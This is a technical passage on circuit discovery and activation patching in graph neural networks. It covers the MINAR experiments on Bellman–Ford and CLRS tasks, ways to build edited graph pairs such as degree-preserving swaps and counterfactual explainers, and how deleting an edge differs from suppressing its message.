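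Finding a longest path is hard in general graphs, but a network's connections all point forward, so they never form a loop. The best path through a connection is then the best path from an input to the connection's start, followed by the connection itself and the best path from its end to an output. An algorithm can find both halves by visiting each neuron once in order. The time for each addition is proportional to the size of the computation graph.

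### A network with a known circuit

The first test case is the two-layer Bellman–Ford network from the previous section, which has 18,240 connections. To train it, He and colleagues copied the set-up from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, in which Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out that such a network needs at least 10 nonzero weights. In each layer, the message function needs one weight for the neighbour's distance, one for the edge length and one to pass their sum on, and the update function needs two more to pass the minimum through. Each node counts as its own neighbour, with an edge length of zero, so the minimum already includes its current estimate.

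Nerem and colleagues also proved that a network must approximate Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size if its loss on a particular small training set is close enough to the minimum. The loss in the proof includes a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. In their experiments, they instead penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values ($L_1$ regularization), which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The test error was 0.006 with this penalty and 0.288 without it.

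In He and colleagues' network, MINAR recovered a circuit with exactly the 10 predicted connections. If these connections have the highest scores, adding three paths is enough to build the circuit. The first path adds 8 connections, running from an input through both layers to the output, and the other two each add one missing input connection.

The test set has 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes, although the training graphs have at most 6. The circuit alone has a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raises the loss to about 21,871, largely because of how the loss is defined. For each graph, it sums $|1 - y_v/\Phi_v|$ over the nodes within two steps of the source, where $y_v$ is the true distance and $\Phi_v$ the prediction, and then it averages these sums over the graphs. A positive prediction that is far too large adds less than 1 per node,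 so the average can reach 21,871 only if some predictions are close to zero. The loss is therefore evidence that the network stopped producing distances, but it does not measure how much worse the network became.

The result confirms that the path construction can recover a known circuit. It is weaker evidence for the attribution scores, because He and colleagues found the same 10 connections by ranking connections by weight size alone, without running the network on any graph. Training had already pushed most of the other weights towards zero. Only a score based on the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight missed the minimal circuit, and it needed 12 connections. Four more training runs from different random starting weights produced circuits that do the same thing with different neurons.

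### Pruning after the network already works

The full network performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but the 10 connections of the final circuit did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000. To find out what happened in between, He and colleagues extracted circuits from saved copies of the network. The working circuit had 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and 31 at epoch 2,000.

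Earlier researchers had seen networks form separate circuits that memorize training examples, then lose those circuits through regularization. Here the extra connections were part of the working circuit, and the penalty gradually compressed it. He and colleagues conclude that good test performance may not be enough when choosing a network to compress, because further training can produce a much smaller circuit with about the same accuracy.

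They saw the same delay in an earlier version of the experiment in which a node did not count as its own neighbour. The aggregation step then returned only the best route through a neighbour, $x_{\text{nbr}}$, and the update function had to compare it with the node's current estimate, $x_{\text{self}}$. In the weights of a 17-connection circuit, they found that it did so by computing

$$\min(x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}) = x_{\text{nbr}} - \max(0,\ x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}}).$$

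If the route through a neighbour has length 5 and the current estimate is 2, the second term is 3 and the result is 2. If the numbers are swapped, the second term is 0 and the result is still 2. This circuit did not work on its own until around epoch 18,000. At epoch 10,000 the extracted circuit had 20 connections, and some of the extra ones also helped compute the minimum.

### A shortcut for reachability

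He and colleagues then trained a network to predict two things at once, each node's distance from the source and whether a path from the source reaches it within two steps. The usual algorithm for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source, then its neighbours, then their neighbours. The network received a separate feature for this task, with 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. It classified every node in the test set correctly.

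For circuit discovery, they flipped this feature along with the distance features and set all edge lengths to zero. MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432. On its own, the circuit classified 98.31% of nodes correctly. Without it, accuracy fell to 81.98%, the same as labeling every node reachable.

The circuit was almost identical to the one for Bellman–Ford. Inspecting its weights, He and colleagues found that it computes the reachability output as

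$$-0.2927\, h + 2.6463,$$

where $h$ is the neuron that represents the shortest-path distance. The network has no separate search. It calls a node reachable if $h$ is below about 9.04, which works because unreachable nodes keep a value near 1000. A reachable node with a long enough path should therefore count as unreachable, so graphs with much longer edges could expose the shortcut. Nothing in the test accuracy had revealed it.

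The discovery came from reading the weights of a small circuit. The scores alone could not have shown which task's features the reachability output used, because the corruption changed the features for both tasks together. An experimenter could test this directly by flipping only the reachability feature. If the network relies on the shortcut alone, its output should not change.

### Seven algorithms in one network

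The second case study is harder and has no known circuit to compare against. Its tasks come from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), a set of 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. In the original benchmark, every node can communicate with every other. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) adapted some of the tasks to networks that send messages only along the edges of the input graph. The case study by He and colleagues uses the seven tasks that fit this format and leaves out the rest, which need intermediate results that link arbitrary pairs of nodes.

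Each of the seven tasks has its own encoder and decoder, but all seven share the two-layer message-passing network between them, which runs repeatedly. MINAR searches only this shared network, which has 99,712 connections. The training graphs have 4 to 16 nodes, the validation graphs 16 and the test graphs 80. To corrupt a graph, He and colleagues set all its input features to zero.

| Task | Features set to zero | Accuracy, 16 nodes (%) | Accuracy, 80 nodes (%) |
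|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | source, positions | 99.90 | 98.25 |
| Depth-first search | source, positions | 70.73 | 36.42 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | source, positions, edge lengths | 93.37 | 81.50 |
| Prim (minimum spanning tree) | source, positions, edge lengths | 81.15 | 48.18 |
| Bellman–Ford | source, positions, edge lengths | 93.75 | 82.55 |
| Articulation points | positions | 94.63 | 97.42 |
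| Bridges | positions | 78.68 | 88.22 |

Depth-first search follows one route as far as it can before turning back. Other models are also weak at it, not just this network. The three baseline models of Minder and colleagues scored 33% to 74% on comparable graphs with 16 nodes and 28% to 41% on those with 80.

For each circuit, He and colleagues report two fidelity scores. $\text{Fid}^+$ is the share of nodes whose prediction changes when they remove the circuit, so a high value means that the circuit is necessary. $\text{Fid}^-$ is the share whose prediction changes when they keep only the circuit, so a low value means that it is sufficient. (The printed formulas give the opposite shares. The definitions here follow the figure captions and are the only ones that make sense of the combined score.) The combined score is a harmonic mean,

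$$\text{CHAR} = \frac{2\,\text{Fid}^+\,(1 - \text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1 - \text{Fid}^-)},$$

which is low whenever either half is low.

For most tasks, attribution patching and the weight-gradient score found better circuits than ranking by weight size, which suggests that the choice of score matters more in this less sparse network. The weight-gradient score often did better than attribution patching, which surprised He and colleagues. The chain rule may explain this result. If we hold the corrupted output fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the activation of neuron $i$ times the gradient at the input of neuron $j$, summed over nodes. Apart from sign and scale, this is an attribution score with 0 in place of the corrupted activation. The corruption in this study also sets values to zero, so the two scores may measure something similar.

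However, the ranking might change under a different test. He and colleagues keep "only the circuit weights", which amounts to setting the rest to zero. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), whether a circuit counts as faithful depends on what researchers replace the other components with (zeros, averages or values from other inputs), and the choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

Fidelity also measures how closely the circuit matches the full network, whether or not the network is right. On depth-first search, a perfectly faithful circuit would reproduce the network's errors along with its correct answers. The name "the depth-first search circuit" refers to the task the researchers trained the network on, but the network may be doing something else.

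### Overlap between tasks

He and colleagues measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the total absolute weight of the connections they share by the total for all connections in either. With $K = 500$, each circuit has less than 1% of the network's connections. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford, which all use edge lengths, overlap substantially. The circuits for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges also overlap strongly, and the standard algorithms for the last two are built on depth-first search.

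He and colleagues suggest that this reuse could explain why training on related tasks together helps graph networks. But the corruptions in the table above could also explain part of the pattern. Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford share a corruption as well as an algorithmic idea, and they are the only tasks with edge lengths set to zero. Connections that carry edge lengths would score highly on all three even if the network used the lengths differently in each. Articulation points and bridges also have identical corruptions, which could explain their overlap. Depth-first search is better evidence for reuse because its reported overlap is with articulation points and bridges, even though its corruption matches that of breadth-first search. A fairer comparison would apply one corruption to all seven tasks, such as removing only the positions, and check whether the same groups appear.

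### Bridges and articulation points

A *bridge* is an edge whose removal would disconnect the graph, and an *articulation point* is a node with the same property. On the three-town road, both edges are bridges and the middle town is an articulation point. Adding a road between the two end towns leaves no bridges or articulation points. The correct answer depends only on the edges, which are the only part of the input that MINAR's corruption leaves unchanged.

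In the shortest-path study, the corruption changes the correct answer, because every distance is 0 when all lengths are zero and almost every node starts at 0. Removing the positions from a bridge task doesn't change the correct answer, so if the output changes, the network has made an error, and the patching experiment traces its source. A graph in which every node has position 0 also never occurs in training, which raises the same concern that Zhang and Nanda had about adding noise.

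If an activation does not depend on the positions, then $z_i' = z_i$ and the formula gives all its connections a score of zero, however important they are. For example, a network that sums messages from neighbouring nodes can count a node's neighbours without using positions. The count would be the same in both runs, so a circuit search would miss it.

The network of He and colleagues takes the maximum of its messages instead of the sum, so their corruption, which removes the positions, also stops the network from using the edges. Without positions, all nodes start with the same features. Every node then receives identical messages, and their maximum is the same whether there are two or ten. The same argument applies at each layer, so all nodes keep equal states as long as every node has a neighbour and all edges carry the same features. The network then can't distinguish the road from the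 triangle. It can use the edges only if something else already distinguishes the nodes, and in these two tasks only the positions can do that.

So removing the positions disables the network's structural computation, and the connections that perform it can receive high scores. Connections that only carry positions to them can also score high, as can any that exploit an accidental link between positions and answers, and the score does not distinguish between these cases. An edge is a bridge exactly when it lies on no cycle, but nothing in this experiment isolates the part of the network that would detect a cycle. He and colleagues also include in the loss the squared difference between the nodes' hidden states in the two runs, with a weight of 0.1, so a connection can score above zero by changing hidden states without affecting any answer.

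The fidelity scores do not have this weakness because He and colleagues compute them on unaltered graphs. A bridge circuit with high fidelity reproduces the network's answers, however its connections were found, but what those connections compute remains unknown. The accuracies also need careful reading because, as Minder and colleagues warn, node accuracy ignores class imbalance. A network that never predicted an articulation point would still be right about every node that is not one.

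He and colleagues write that a corrupted input should specifically target the behaviour of interest. Changing edges, an option they mention for these two tasks, would do this because the positions could stay the same while the correct answer changes.

### Positions are row numbers in another form

The positions bring back the node ordering that message passing was supposed to make irrelevant. According to *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), the CLRS benchmark by default gives node $i$ of $n$ the position $(i-1)/n$, so node 3 has position 0.125 in every 16-node graph.

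The benchmark includes positions because some algorithms need a rule for breaking ties. Suppose a depth-first search starts at town 1 of the triangle and always visits the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour. It goes to town 2 and then to town 3, so town 2 is the predecessor of town 3. If the other two towns exchange numbers, the search visits them in the opposite order and the predecessors change. Without positions, the task would have two correct answers and an equivariant network could not select one. The network is still equivariant if the positions move with the nodes, so it can pass the relabelling check, but its answers can depend on how the data file happened to number the nodes.

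This dependence has no justification for bridges, but a network may learn it anyway. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* warns that models may rely on spurious correlations with the positions, which shift as graphs get larger. It proposes drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 during training and assigning them as positions in sorted order, which varies the spacing but preserves the order.

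A network also doesn't necessarily use positions as intended. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) shuffled the positions in training and testing, and used the shuffled positions to break ties in the correct answers. The Bellman–Ford network still predicted only one solution, whatever the shuffle. The depth-first network was too inaccurate to produce any correct solutions on 16-node graphs.

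Shuffling positions is also a better corruption than setting them to zero. The experimenter keeps the edges and assigns the same set of positions to the nodes in a different order. Both inputs then look like training graphs, because the training graphs are random and every numbering of a graph is equally likely. For bridges and articulation points, the correct answer is the same in both runs, so a change in the output would show that the model depends on the numbering, and patching could locate the connections responsible. For depth-first search, the shuffle can change the correct answer, in which case the two inputs form an ordinary pair of clean and corrupted graphs.

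## Building graph pairs that differ by a few edges

An experiment on how a network detects bridges has to change edges, and the resulting pair of graphs is usable only if it meets four conditions.

The experimenter must know which node in one graph matches which node in the other, because He and colleagues require the two inputs to align. Any edit that keeps all the nodes preserves this matching.

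The correct answer must change in a known way between the two graphs. On algorithmic tasks, the experimenter can check this by running the algorithm on both graphs and comparing the answers. It is best to compare every answer, because an edit meant to change the status of one edge may also change the status of others.

The two graphs in a pair should match in every quantity that is not under study, above all the number of nodes, the number of edges and the *degree* of each node (its number of neighbours). Among random graphs that are just dense enough to be connected, those with more edges tend to have fewer bridges, so a network could learn to predict fewer bridges wherever degrees are high. If the corrupted graph has an extra edge, a change in the output might reflect this shortcut rather than cycle detection.

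Finally, the corrupted graph could plausibly have appeared in training. For the bridge task, He and colleagues trained on random graphs with $n$ = 4, 7, 11, 13 or 16 nodes, connecting each pair of nodes with probability $\log n / n$. A 16-node graph then has 20.8 edges on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Adding one edge is well within this variation, but adding 30 would take the graph far outside the training data. Graphs with the same nodes and the same number of edges are equally likely under this rule, so an edit that keeps the number of edges does not change the graph's probability.

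### Four kinds of edit

| Edit | Change in number of edges | Change in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Add $u$–$v$ | +1 | $u$ and $v$ gain one |
| Delete $u$–$v$ | −1 | $u$ and $v$ lose one |
| Move $u$–$v$ to $u$–$w$ | 0 | $v$ loses one, $w$ gains one |
| Swap $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ for $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$ | 0 | none |

The last edit is a *degree-preserving swap*, which replaces two edges among four different nodes with two new ones, so that each node loses one neighbour and gains another. The new edges must not already exist. If edges have lengths, the new edges can reuse the old lengths, which keeps the overall set of lengths but may change which lengths meet at a given node. A swap can still change the number of triangles, the distances between nodes and whether the graph is connected. It therefore suits experiments on those properties, but in any other experiment they also have to match across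 the pair.

### How far an edit spreads

Suppose two graphs have the same nodes and node features but differ in some edges. Call a node an endpoint if a changed edge touches it. In a message-passing network with sum aggregation, all nodes have the same state in both graphs before layer 1. In layer 1, a node that is not an endpoint receives the same messages from the same neighbours in both graphs, so only endpoints can change. In layer 2, their neighbours receive changed messages. If $D_\ell$ is the set of nodes whose states can differ after layer $\ell$, and $N(D_\ell)$ is the set of their neighbours, then

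$$D_1 = \{\text{endpoints}\}, \qquad D_{\ell+1} = D_\ell \cup N(D_\ell),$$

so after layer $\ell$ the edit can have changed only nodes within $\ell-1$ steps of an endpoint. We can count the steps in either graph. A shortest route to the nearest endpoint never uses a changed edge, because both ends of a changed edge are themselves endpoints.

Some networks also divide each message by a function of the degrees. In a graph convolutional network, a common design of this kind, one layer is

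$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W^{(\ell)} h_u^{(\ell)}\Big),$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ holds learned weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $d_u$ is the degree of $u$ plus one. Adding an edge at $u$ raises $d_u$, which rescales the messages from $u$ to all its neighbours in layer 1 already. The edit therefore spreads one step further, to nodes within $\ell$ steps of an endpoint, provided the software recomputes the degrees. A degree-preserving swap leaves every $d_u$ unchanged and brings the limit back to $\ell-1$.

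*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes this extra step in its search for edits that change the prediction for a single node. For an $l$-layer network of this type, its candidate deletions are the edges within $l+1$ steps of that node. A message along an edge between nodes $l$ and $l+1$ steps away cannot reach the target within $l$ layers, but deleting the edge changes the degree of the nearer node, which can change the target's output.

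Neither limit holds if every node attends to every other, or if the node features depend on the whole graph, as Laplacian eigenvector features do. Where a limit does hold, nodes beyond it have identical states in both runs, so a quick test of the code is to check that patching them has no effect.

Edited edges also limit what a patch can restore. In GPT-2 small, copying the residual stream at every token from the donor run reproduces the donor's answer exactly, because later layers have no other input. In a graph network, later layers also take the edges as input, and the patched run still uses the recipient's edges. Even patching every node at a middle layer may therefore leave the rescaled score below 1 or push it above 1.

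### A bridge and its control

In one example, two four-node cycles, 1–2–3–4 and 5–6–7–8, are joined by the edge 4–5, the graph's only bridge. Adding the edge 2–7 connects the cycles a second time, so 4–5 now lies on the cycle 4–1–2–7–6–5 and is no longer a bridge. Adding 1–3 instead leaves 4–5 a bridge. Both edits add one edge and raise two nodes from degree 2 to degree 3, so adding 1–3 can serve as a control.

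The experimenter patches between the original graph and each edited version, using the network's score for "4–5 is a bridge" as the metric. A component that only responds to extra edges or higher degrees should have a similar effect in both experiments. A component that helps detect the cycle should have an effect only for the 2–7 edit. Raw changes in the metric work better here than rescaled scores, because a correct network gives nearly the same answer on both graphs of the control pair, so rescaling would divide by almost zero. The experimenter can also patch directly between the two edited graphs, which have ten edges each but different answers.

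The nodes whose states can differ from the original are as follows:

| After layer | Adding 2–7, sum aggregation | Adding 2–7, degree normalization | Adding 1–3, sum aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | all | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | all | all | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

With sum aggregation, the edge 2–7 cannot affect nodes 4 and 5 until layer 3, so a two-layer network would give the same answer about 4–5 with or without that edge. The control edge is closer and can affect node 4 in layer 2.

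The control, 1–3, also creates two triangles, while 2–7 creates none. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty for implausible edits that can measure this mismatch. One part sums each node's change in degree divided by one more than its old degree, which gives $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ for both edits. The other part sums the changes in each node's *clustering coefficient*, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge. This sum is 0 for 2–7 and $\tfrac23 + 1 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac83$ for 1–3, with the terms for nodes 1 to 4 in order.

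Longer cycles solve both problems. Suppose the bridge 1–7 joins the six-node cycles 1–2–3–4–5–6 and 7–8–9–10–11–12. Adding 3–12 puts 1–7 on a cycle, while adding 3–6 does not. Neither edit creates a triangle, and in both cases the new edge joins a node one step from the bridge to a node two steps from it.

In the eight-node graph, we can keep every degree fixed by replacing edges 2–3 and 6–7 with 2–7 and 3–6. Edge 4–5 then lies on the cycle 4–3–6–5, so it is no longer a bridge. As a control, we can replace 1–2 and 3–4 in the original graph with 1–3 and 2–4, which only rearranges the first cycle and leaves 4–5 as a bridge.

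He and colleagues did not train on graphs of any of these sizes. To meet the last condition, an experimenter can start from a random graph of the right size and find a bridge in it. Removing the bridge would split its connected component into two sides. Any new edge between the two sides stops it from being a bridge, and any new edge within one side is a possible control. However, a new edge within a side can put other bridges on a cycle, so the experimenter should recompute the answers for the whole graph.

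### A six-node cycle and two triangles

A pair can meet all four conditions and still be useless for a particular network. For example, replacing edges 3–4 and 6–1 in the six-node cycle 1–2–3–4–5–6 with 1–3 and 4–6 produces two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. Every node still has two neighbours, but the graph is no longer connected.

If all nodes have the same features, a message-passing network cannot distinguish these graphs, even if it sums its messages or normalizes them by degree. Every node receives two identical messages at each layer, so all nodes in both graphs have the same state after that layer. Patching therefore replaces a vector with an identical copy and has zero effect for every component and node, however the nodes are matched between the graphs. The rescaled score is $0/0$, so the experimenter should report the raw change.

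A more powerful aggregation function would not help. The *Weisfeiler–Lehman test* compares graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node based on its own label and its neighbours' labels. Rizki, Lekbour and Renton, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, describe the Graph Isomorphism Network, a well-known design, as equal in power to this test. But the test gives every node in this pair the same label too.

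The problem also affects bridges. If we add the edge 2–5 to both graphs, it is a bridge between the two triangles but only a chord in the cycle. In both graphs, nodes 2 and 5 are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours, both of degree 2. Each of the remaining four nodes has one neighbour of degree 3 and one of degree 2. The nodes therefore have the same states in both graphs at every layer, so the network must classify 2–5 the same way in both. To classify both correctly, it needs positions or some other feature that distinguishes the nodes.

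This makes the pair a good negative control. If patching has an effect in a network whose node features are supposedly identical, either the code is wrong or the network receives extra information. If the network receives node positions, as in the network of He and colleagues, an effect is legitimate, because node 3 has different neighbours in the two graphs, with different positions. But the effect may depend on how the nodes are numbered, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the positions assigned in other orders.

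### Counterfactual explanations as a source of pairs

Pairs are easy to construct by hand for bridges, but not for a network that predicts whether a molecule is toxic. A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to an input that changes the model's prediction, and several existing methods search for such changes in graphs automatically. These methods could supply candidate pairs, though He et al. did not use them.

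According to Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, the early methods could only delete edges, because they built on earlier techniques that look for an important part of the input graph. One of them, CF-GNNExplainer, multiplies the adjacency matrix $A$ entry by entry with a mask $P$, which it learns by gradient descent. For the edited matrix $\hat A_{ij} = P_{ij} A_{ij}$,

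$$\frac{\partial \hat A_{ij}}{\partial P_{ij}} = A_{ij},$$

which is 0 if there is no edge between $i$ and $j$. The search therefore never receives a signal to add an edge. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this makes it fail. A bank approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and a degree above 3 in a social network. Alice has an income of 6 and a degree of 3, so she needs another connection, and deleting edges only takes her further from approval.

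De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, introduced XPlore in March 2026 to remove this restriction. XPlore drops the multiplication by $A$ and stores the edges in the learned matrix itself:

1. Set $\bar P$ to the adjacency matrix plus a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Turn $\bar P$ into a graph by applying a threshold to each entry, and run the trained network on it.
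3. Compute a loss that rewards moving away from the original prediction and penalizes distance from the original graph. The first part drops out once the prediction has changed.
4. Update $\bar P$ by gradient descent. The threshold has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats it as if it were the identity function.
5. Repeat, 50 times in the recommended setting, and keep the closest graph found that has a different prediction.

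XPlore multiplies the node features by a second learned matrix, so it can change them too. De Sanctis and colleagues tested it against six other methods on 18 data sets. Its *validity*, the share of graphs for which it changed the prediction, was the highest or joint highest on 17 of the 18 data sets. They report an average improvement over the second-best method of 15.1% in their results and 17.3% in their conclusion.

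Changing features as well as edges is a drawback for patching because it mixes two kinds of corruption. De Sanctis and colleagues also tested a version that changes only edges, but its validity was much lower on some data sets. Validity fell from 79.8% to 38.9% on molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, and from 65.4% to 17.1% on proteins.

The edits are also far from minimal. On many data sets, XPlore made more changes than the original graph has nodes and edges, and on one synthetic set it made 7.6 times as many. The starting point may partly explain this. As printed, the threshold counts an edge as present if the sigmoid of its entry is at least 0.5, that is, if the entry is at least 0. Missing edges start at 0 plus noise, so about half of them would be present in the first graph tried. A code fragment in the appendix omits the sigmoid and would not have this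 problem. XPlore also accepts a matrix $\Gamma$ that makes chosen edges more or less likely at the start. Under the printed rule, setting it to −0.5 for all missing edges would make the first graph almost identical to the original.

Villia and colleagues compared several other methods, but not XPlore. In one of their data sets, BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random base graph with either a five-node cycle or a small house shape attached. The attached shape, or *motif*, determines the correct label. The graphs have 25 nodes and about 25 edges.

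| Method | Validity | Mean number of edits | Share of edits touching the motif | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of up to two deletions and two additions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| GCFExplainer (rules shared by many graphs) | 1.00 | 4.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| CF² (deletions only) | 0.79 | 5.06 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| D4Explainer (diffusion model) | 0.88 | 36.72 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| RSGG-CE (generative adversarial network) | 0.96 | 8.53 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
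| GIST (style transfer) | 0.57 | 29.64 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Minimality is the share of subsets of the edits that leave the prediction unchanged. A value below 1 means that some of the edits would have been enough to change it, so it helps to try undoing edits one at a time. Zhang and colleagues automate this. On Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, ATEX-CF needs fewer than two edits on average.

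On small graphs, the simplest method, the search in the first row, is also the best source of minimal pairs. It could try about 12 million combinations on a graph of this size, but it always found a single edge that was enough. On real-world data, it often ran out of time, and its validity fell to between 0.44 and 0.65.

### Edits that change the prediction but not the answer

An adversarial attack also makes a small edit that changes a prediction, but its purpose is to cause an error. Zhang and colleagues use this overlap in ATEX-CF, where an existing attack method supplies the candidate edges to add. Because of the same overlap, a search that rewards any change in prediction may return a graph on which the model is wrong. Patching such a pair would locate the components behind the error, which the experimenter might mistake for the components that solve the task.

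De Sanctis and colleagues trained a network to predict whether graphs in their Tree-Cycles data set contain a cycle, and it was right on every test graph. CF-GNNExplainer changed the network's prediction for 50% of the graphs, all of them trees, which have no cycles. It can only delete edges, and deleting edges from a tree never creates a cycle, so every change counted as a success was an error by the network. CF² also changed the prediction for 50% of the graphs, and it altered the same fraction of the nodes and edges in each one, 0.491. A tree with 28 nodes has 27 edges, and $27/55 = 0.491$, so CF² probably deleted every edge.

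The usual scores do not detect this. Validity measures only whether the prediction changed. The *fidelity* score of De Sanctis and colleagues compares the new prediction with the original graph's correct label, even though that label may no longer apply after the edit.

One reply is to constrain the search. Limiting the number of edits and adding penalties like those of Zhang and colleagues prevents the search from deleting every edge. ATEX-CF can also penalize additions more than deletions, for networks in which new connections are unrealistic. With a budget of 20 on Cora, raising the penalty for an addition from 1 to 21 prevents additions entirely and lowers the share of predictions changed from 70% to 42%.

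But small edits can be adversarial too. Each edit in the first row of the table changes a single edge, and only 60% of these edges touch the motif. In the other 40% or so of the graphs, changing one edge elsewhere was enough to change the prediction. Some of these edges may have closed a second five-node cycle in the base graph, making the correct label ambiguous, but otherwise the correct label stayed the same. On a variant in which a third of the motifs lack an edge, 76% of the single-edge changes missed the motif.

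Molecular graphs must follow stricter rules. Each type of atom forms a characteristic number of bonds, its valence, and swapping two bonds of the same type preserves this number at every atom. General-purpose searches do not enforce such rules. De Sanctis and colleagues warn that XPlore may break them. Rizki and colleagues, who removed edges from molecular graphs, write that their results do not yet count as molecules, and mention MEG, an earlier method designed to produce valid molecules. A valid molecule is a more plausible input, but the experimenter cannot tell from these rules whether it is toxic or can enter the brain, and so needs a measurement to know whether the prediction should have changed.

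The most reliable safeguard is to compute the correct answer for the edited graph, which is possible on algorithmic tasks. On Tree-Cycles, no search is needed, because adding any missing edge to a tree creates exactly one cycle. XPlore changed the prediction for every graph in this data set, but it made well over a hundred changes per graph on average.

An experimenter who searches for pairs can sort them by whether the correct answer and the model's prediction changed. If both changed, the pair is suitable for finding the circuit that solves the task. If only the prediction changed, the pair is adversarial and can help explain the error. If neither changed, the pair can serve as a control.

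If an edit changes the correct answer but not the prediction, the network failed to respond to the edit. Searching for changed predictions excludes these pairs, so the resulting collection makes the network look more reliable than it is. It is better to choose edits by their effect on the correct answer, then record how often the prediction changes with it.

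## Deleting an edge versus silencing its message

An experimenter could test what the extra edge 2–7 does in a graph convolutional network by deleting it from the eight-node graph in the last section and running the network again. Deleting the edge stops nodes 2 and 7 from exchanging messages, but it also lowers their degrees, which rescales the messages on their other edges. For example, the weight on the message from 2 to 1 rises from $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 4} = 0.289$ to $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 3} = 0.333$. If the output changes, either the missing messages or the new weights could be responsible.

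Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two interventions. *Structural deletion* removes an edge and recomputes everything that depends on the edge set, such as degrees, neighbourhoods and attention weights. *Message suppression* keeps the edge but sets its message to zero. In the example, suppressing the messages along edge 2–7 changes only nodes 2 and 7 in layer 1, whereas deleting the edge also affects their neighbours.

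### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro and colleagues write a message-passing layer with an explicit weight on each message:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}(E, H^{(\ell)})\, \psi\big(h_u^{(\ell)}, h_v^{(\ell)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\psi$ computes the message, $\phi$ updates the node, and the weight $c_{uv}$ may depend on the edge set $E$ and on the node states $H^{(\ell)}$. The two interventions give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

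- The aggregation *absorbs zero*, meaning that extra messages of zero never change its result. A sum absorbs zero. A mean does not, because the zeros count towards the number it divides by.
- The weights do not depend on the edge set. For the same node states, removing some edges leaves the weights on all the others unchanged. A constant weight of 1 meets this condition, but degree normalization and attention do not.

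The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs start from the same node features. If the node states are the same before a layer, the messages on the surviving edges are also the same, and the second condition ensures that their weights are too. The suppression run also includes zero messages, which the aggregation ignores. The node states are therefore the same after the layer, and so is any output computed from the final states.

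Di Mauro and colleagues checked this on untrained networks by trying every possible set of removed edges in a small irregular graph.

| Network | Absorbs zero | Weights independent of edges | Largest difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | yes | no | 0.605 |
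| GATv2, an attention network | yes | no | 0.715 |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A layer that multiplies each message by the number of messages and then averages the results violates both conditions, but its output is the sum of the original messages, so deleting an edge and silencing its message have the same effect.

For layers that sum their weighted messages, the difference after the first aggregation has a closed form. If $U$ is the set of removed edges, the total that node $v$ receives under deletion minus the total under suppression is

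$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U, X) - c_{uv}(E, X)\big]\, \psi(x_u, x_v).$$

The removed edges contribute nothing in either run, so they do not appear in this sum, and the whole difference comes from edges the experimenter did not touch. A larger change in weights does not always produce a larger difference, because the terms can cancel. Di Mauro and colleagues give the example of two messages, 1 and −1, whose weights both change by 2. The difference is 0, whereas if the weight of a single message of 1 changes by 1, the difference is 1.

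### A node with three neighbours

Suppose node $v$ averages the messages from $a$, $b$ and $c$, so each has a weight of $\tfrac13$. If we delete the edges from $a$ and $b$, the weight of $c$ becomes 1. If we only suppress their messages, it stays at $\tfrac13$. The consequences depend on the messages:

| Messages from $a$, $b$, $c$ | Intact | $a$ and $b$ deleted | $a$ and $b$ suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
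| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Only suppression has an effect in the first row, and only deletion has one in the second. Both results are correct, because deletion gives what $v$ would receive if $c$ were its only neighbour, while suppression gives what $v$ would receive if $a$ and $b$ were still neighbours but sent nothing.

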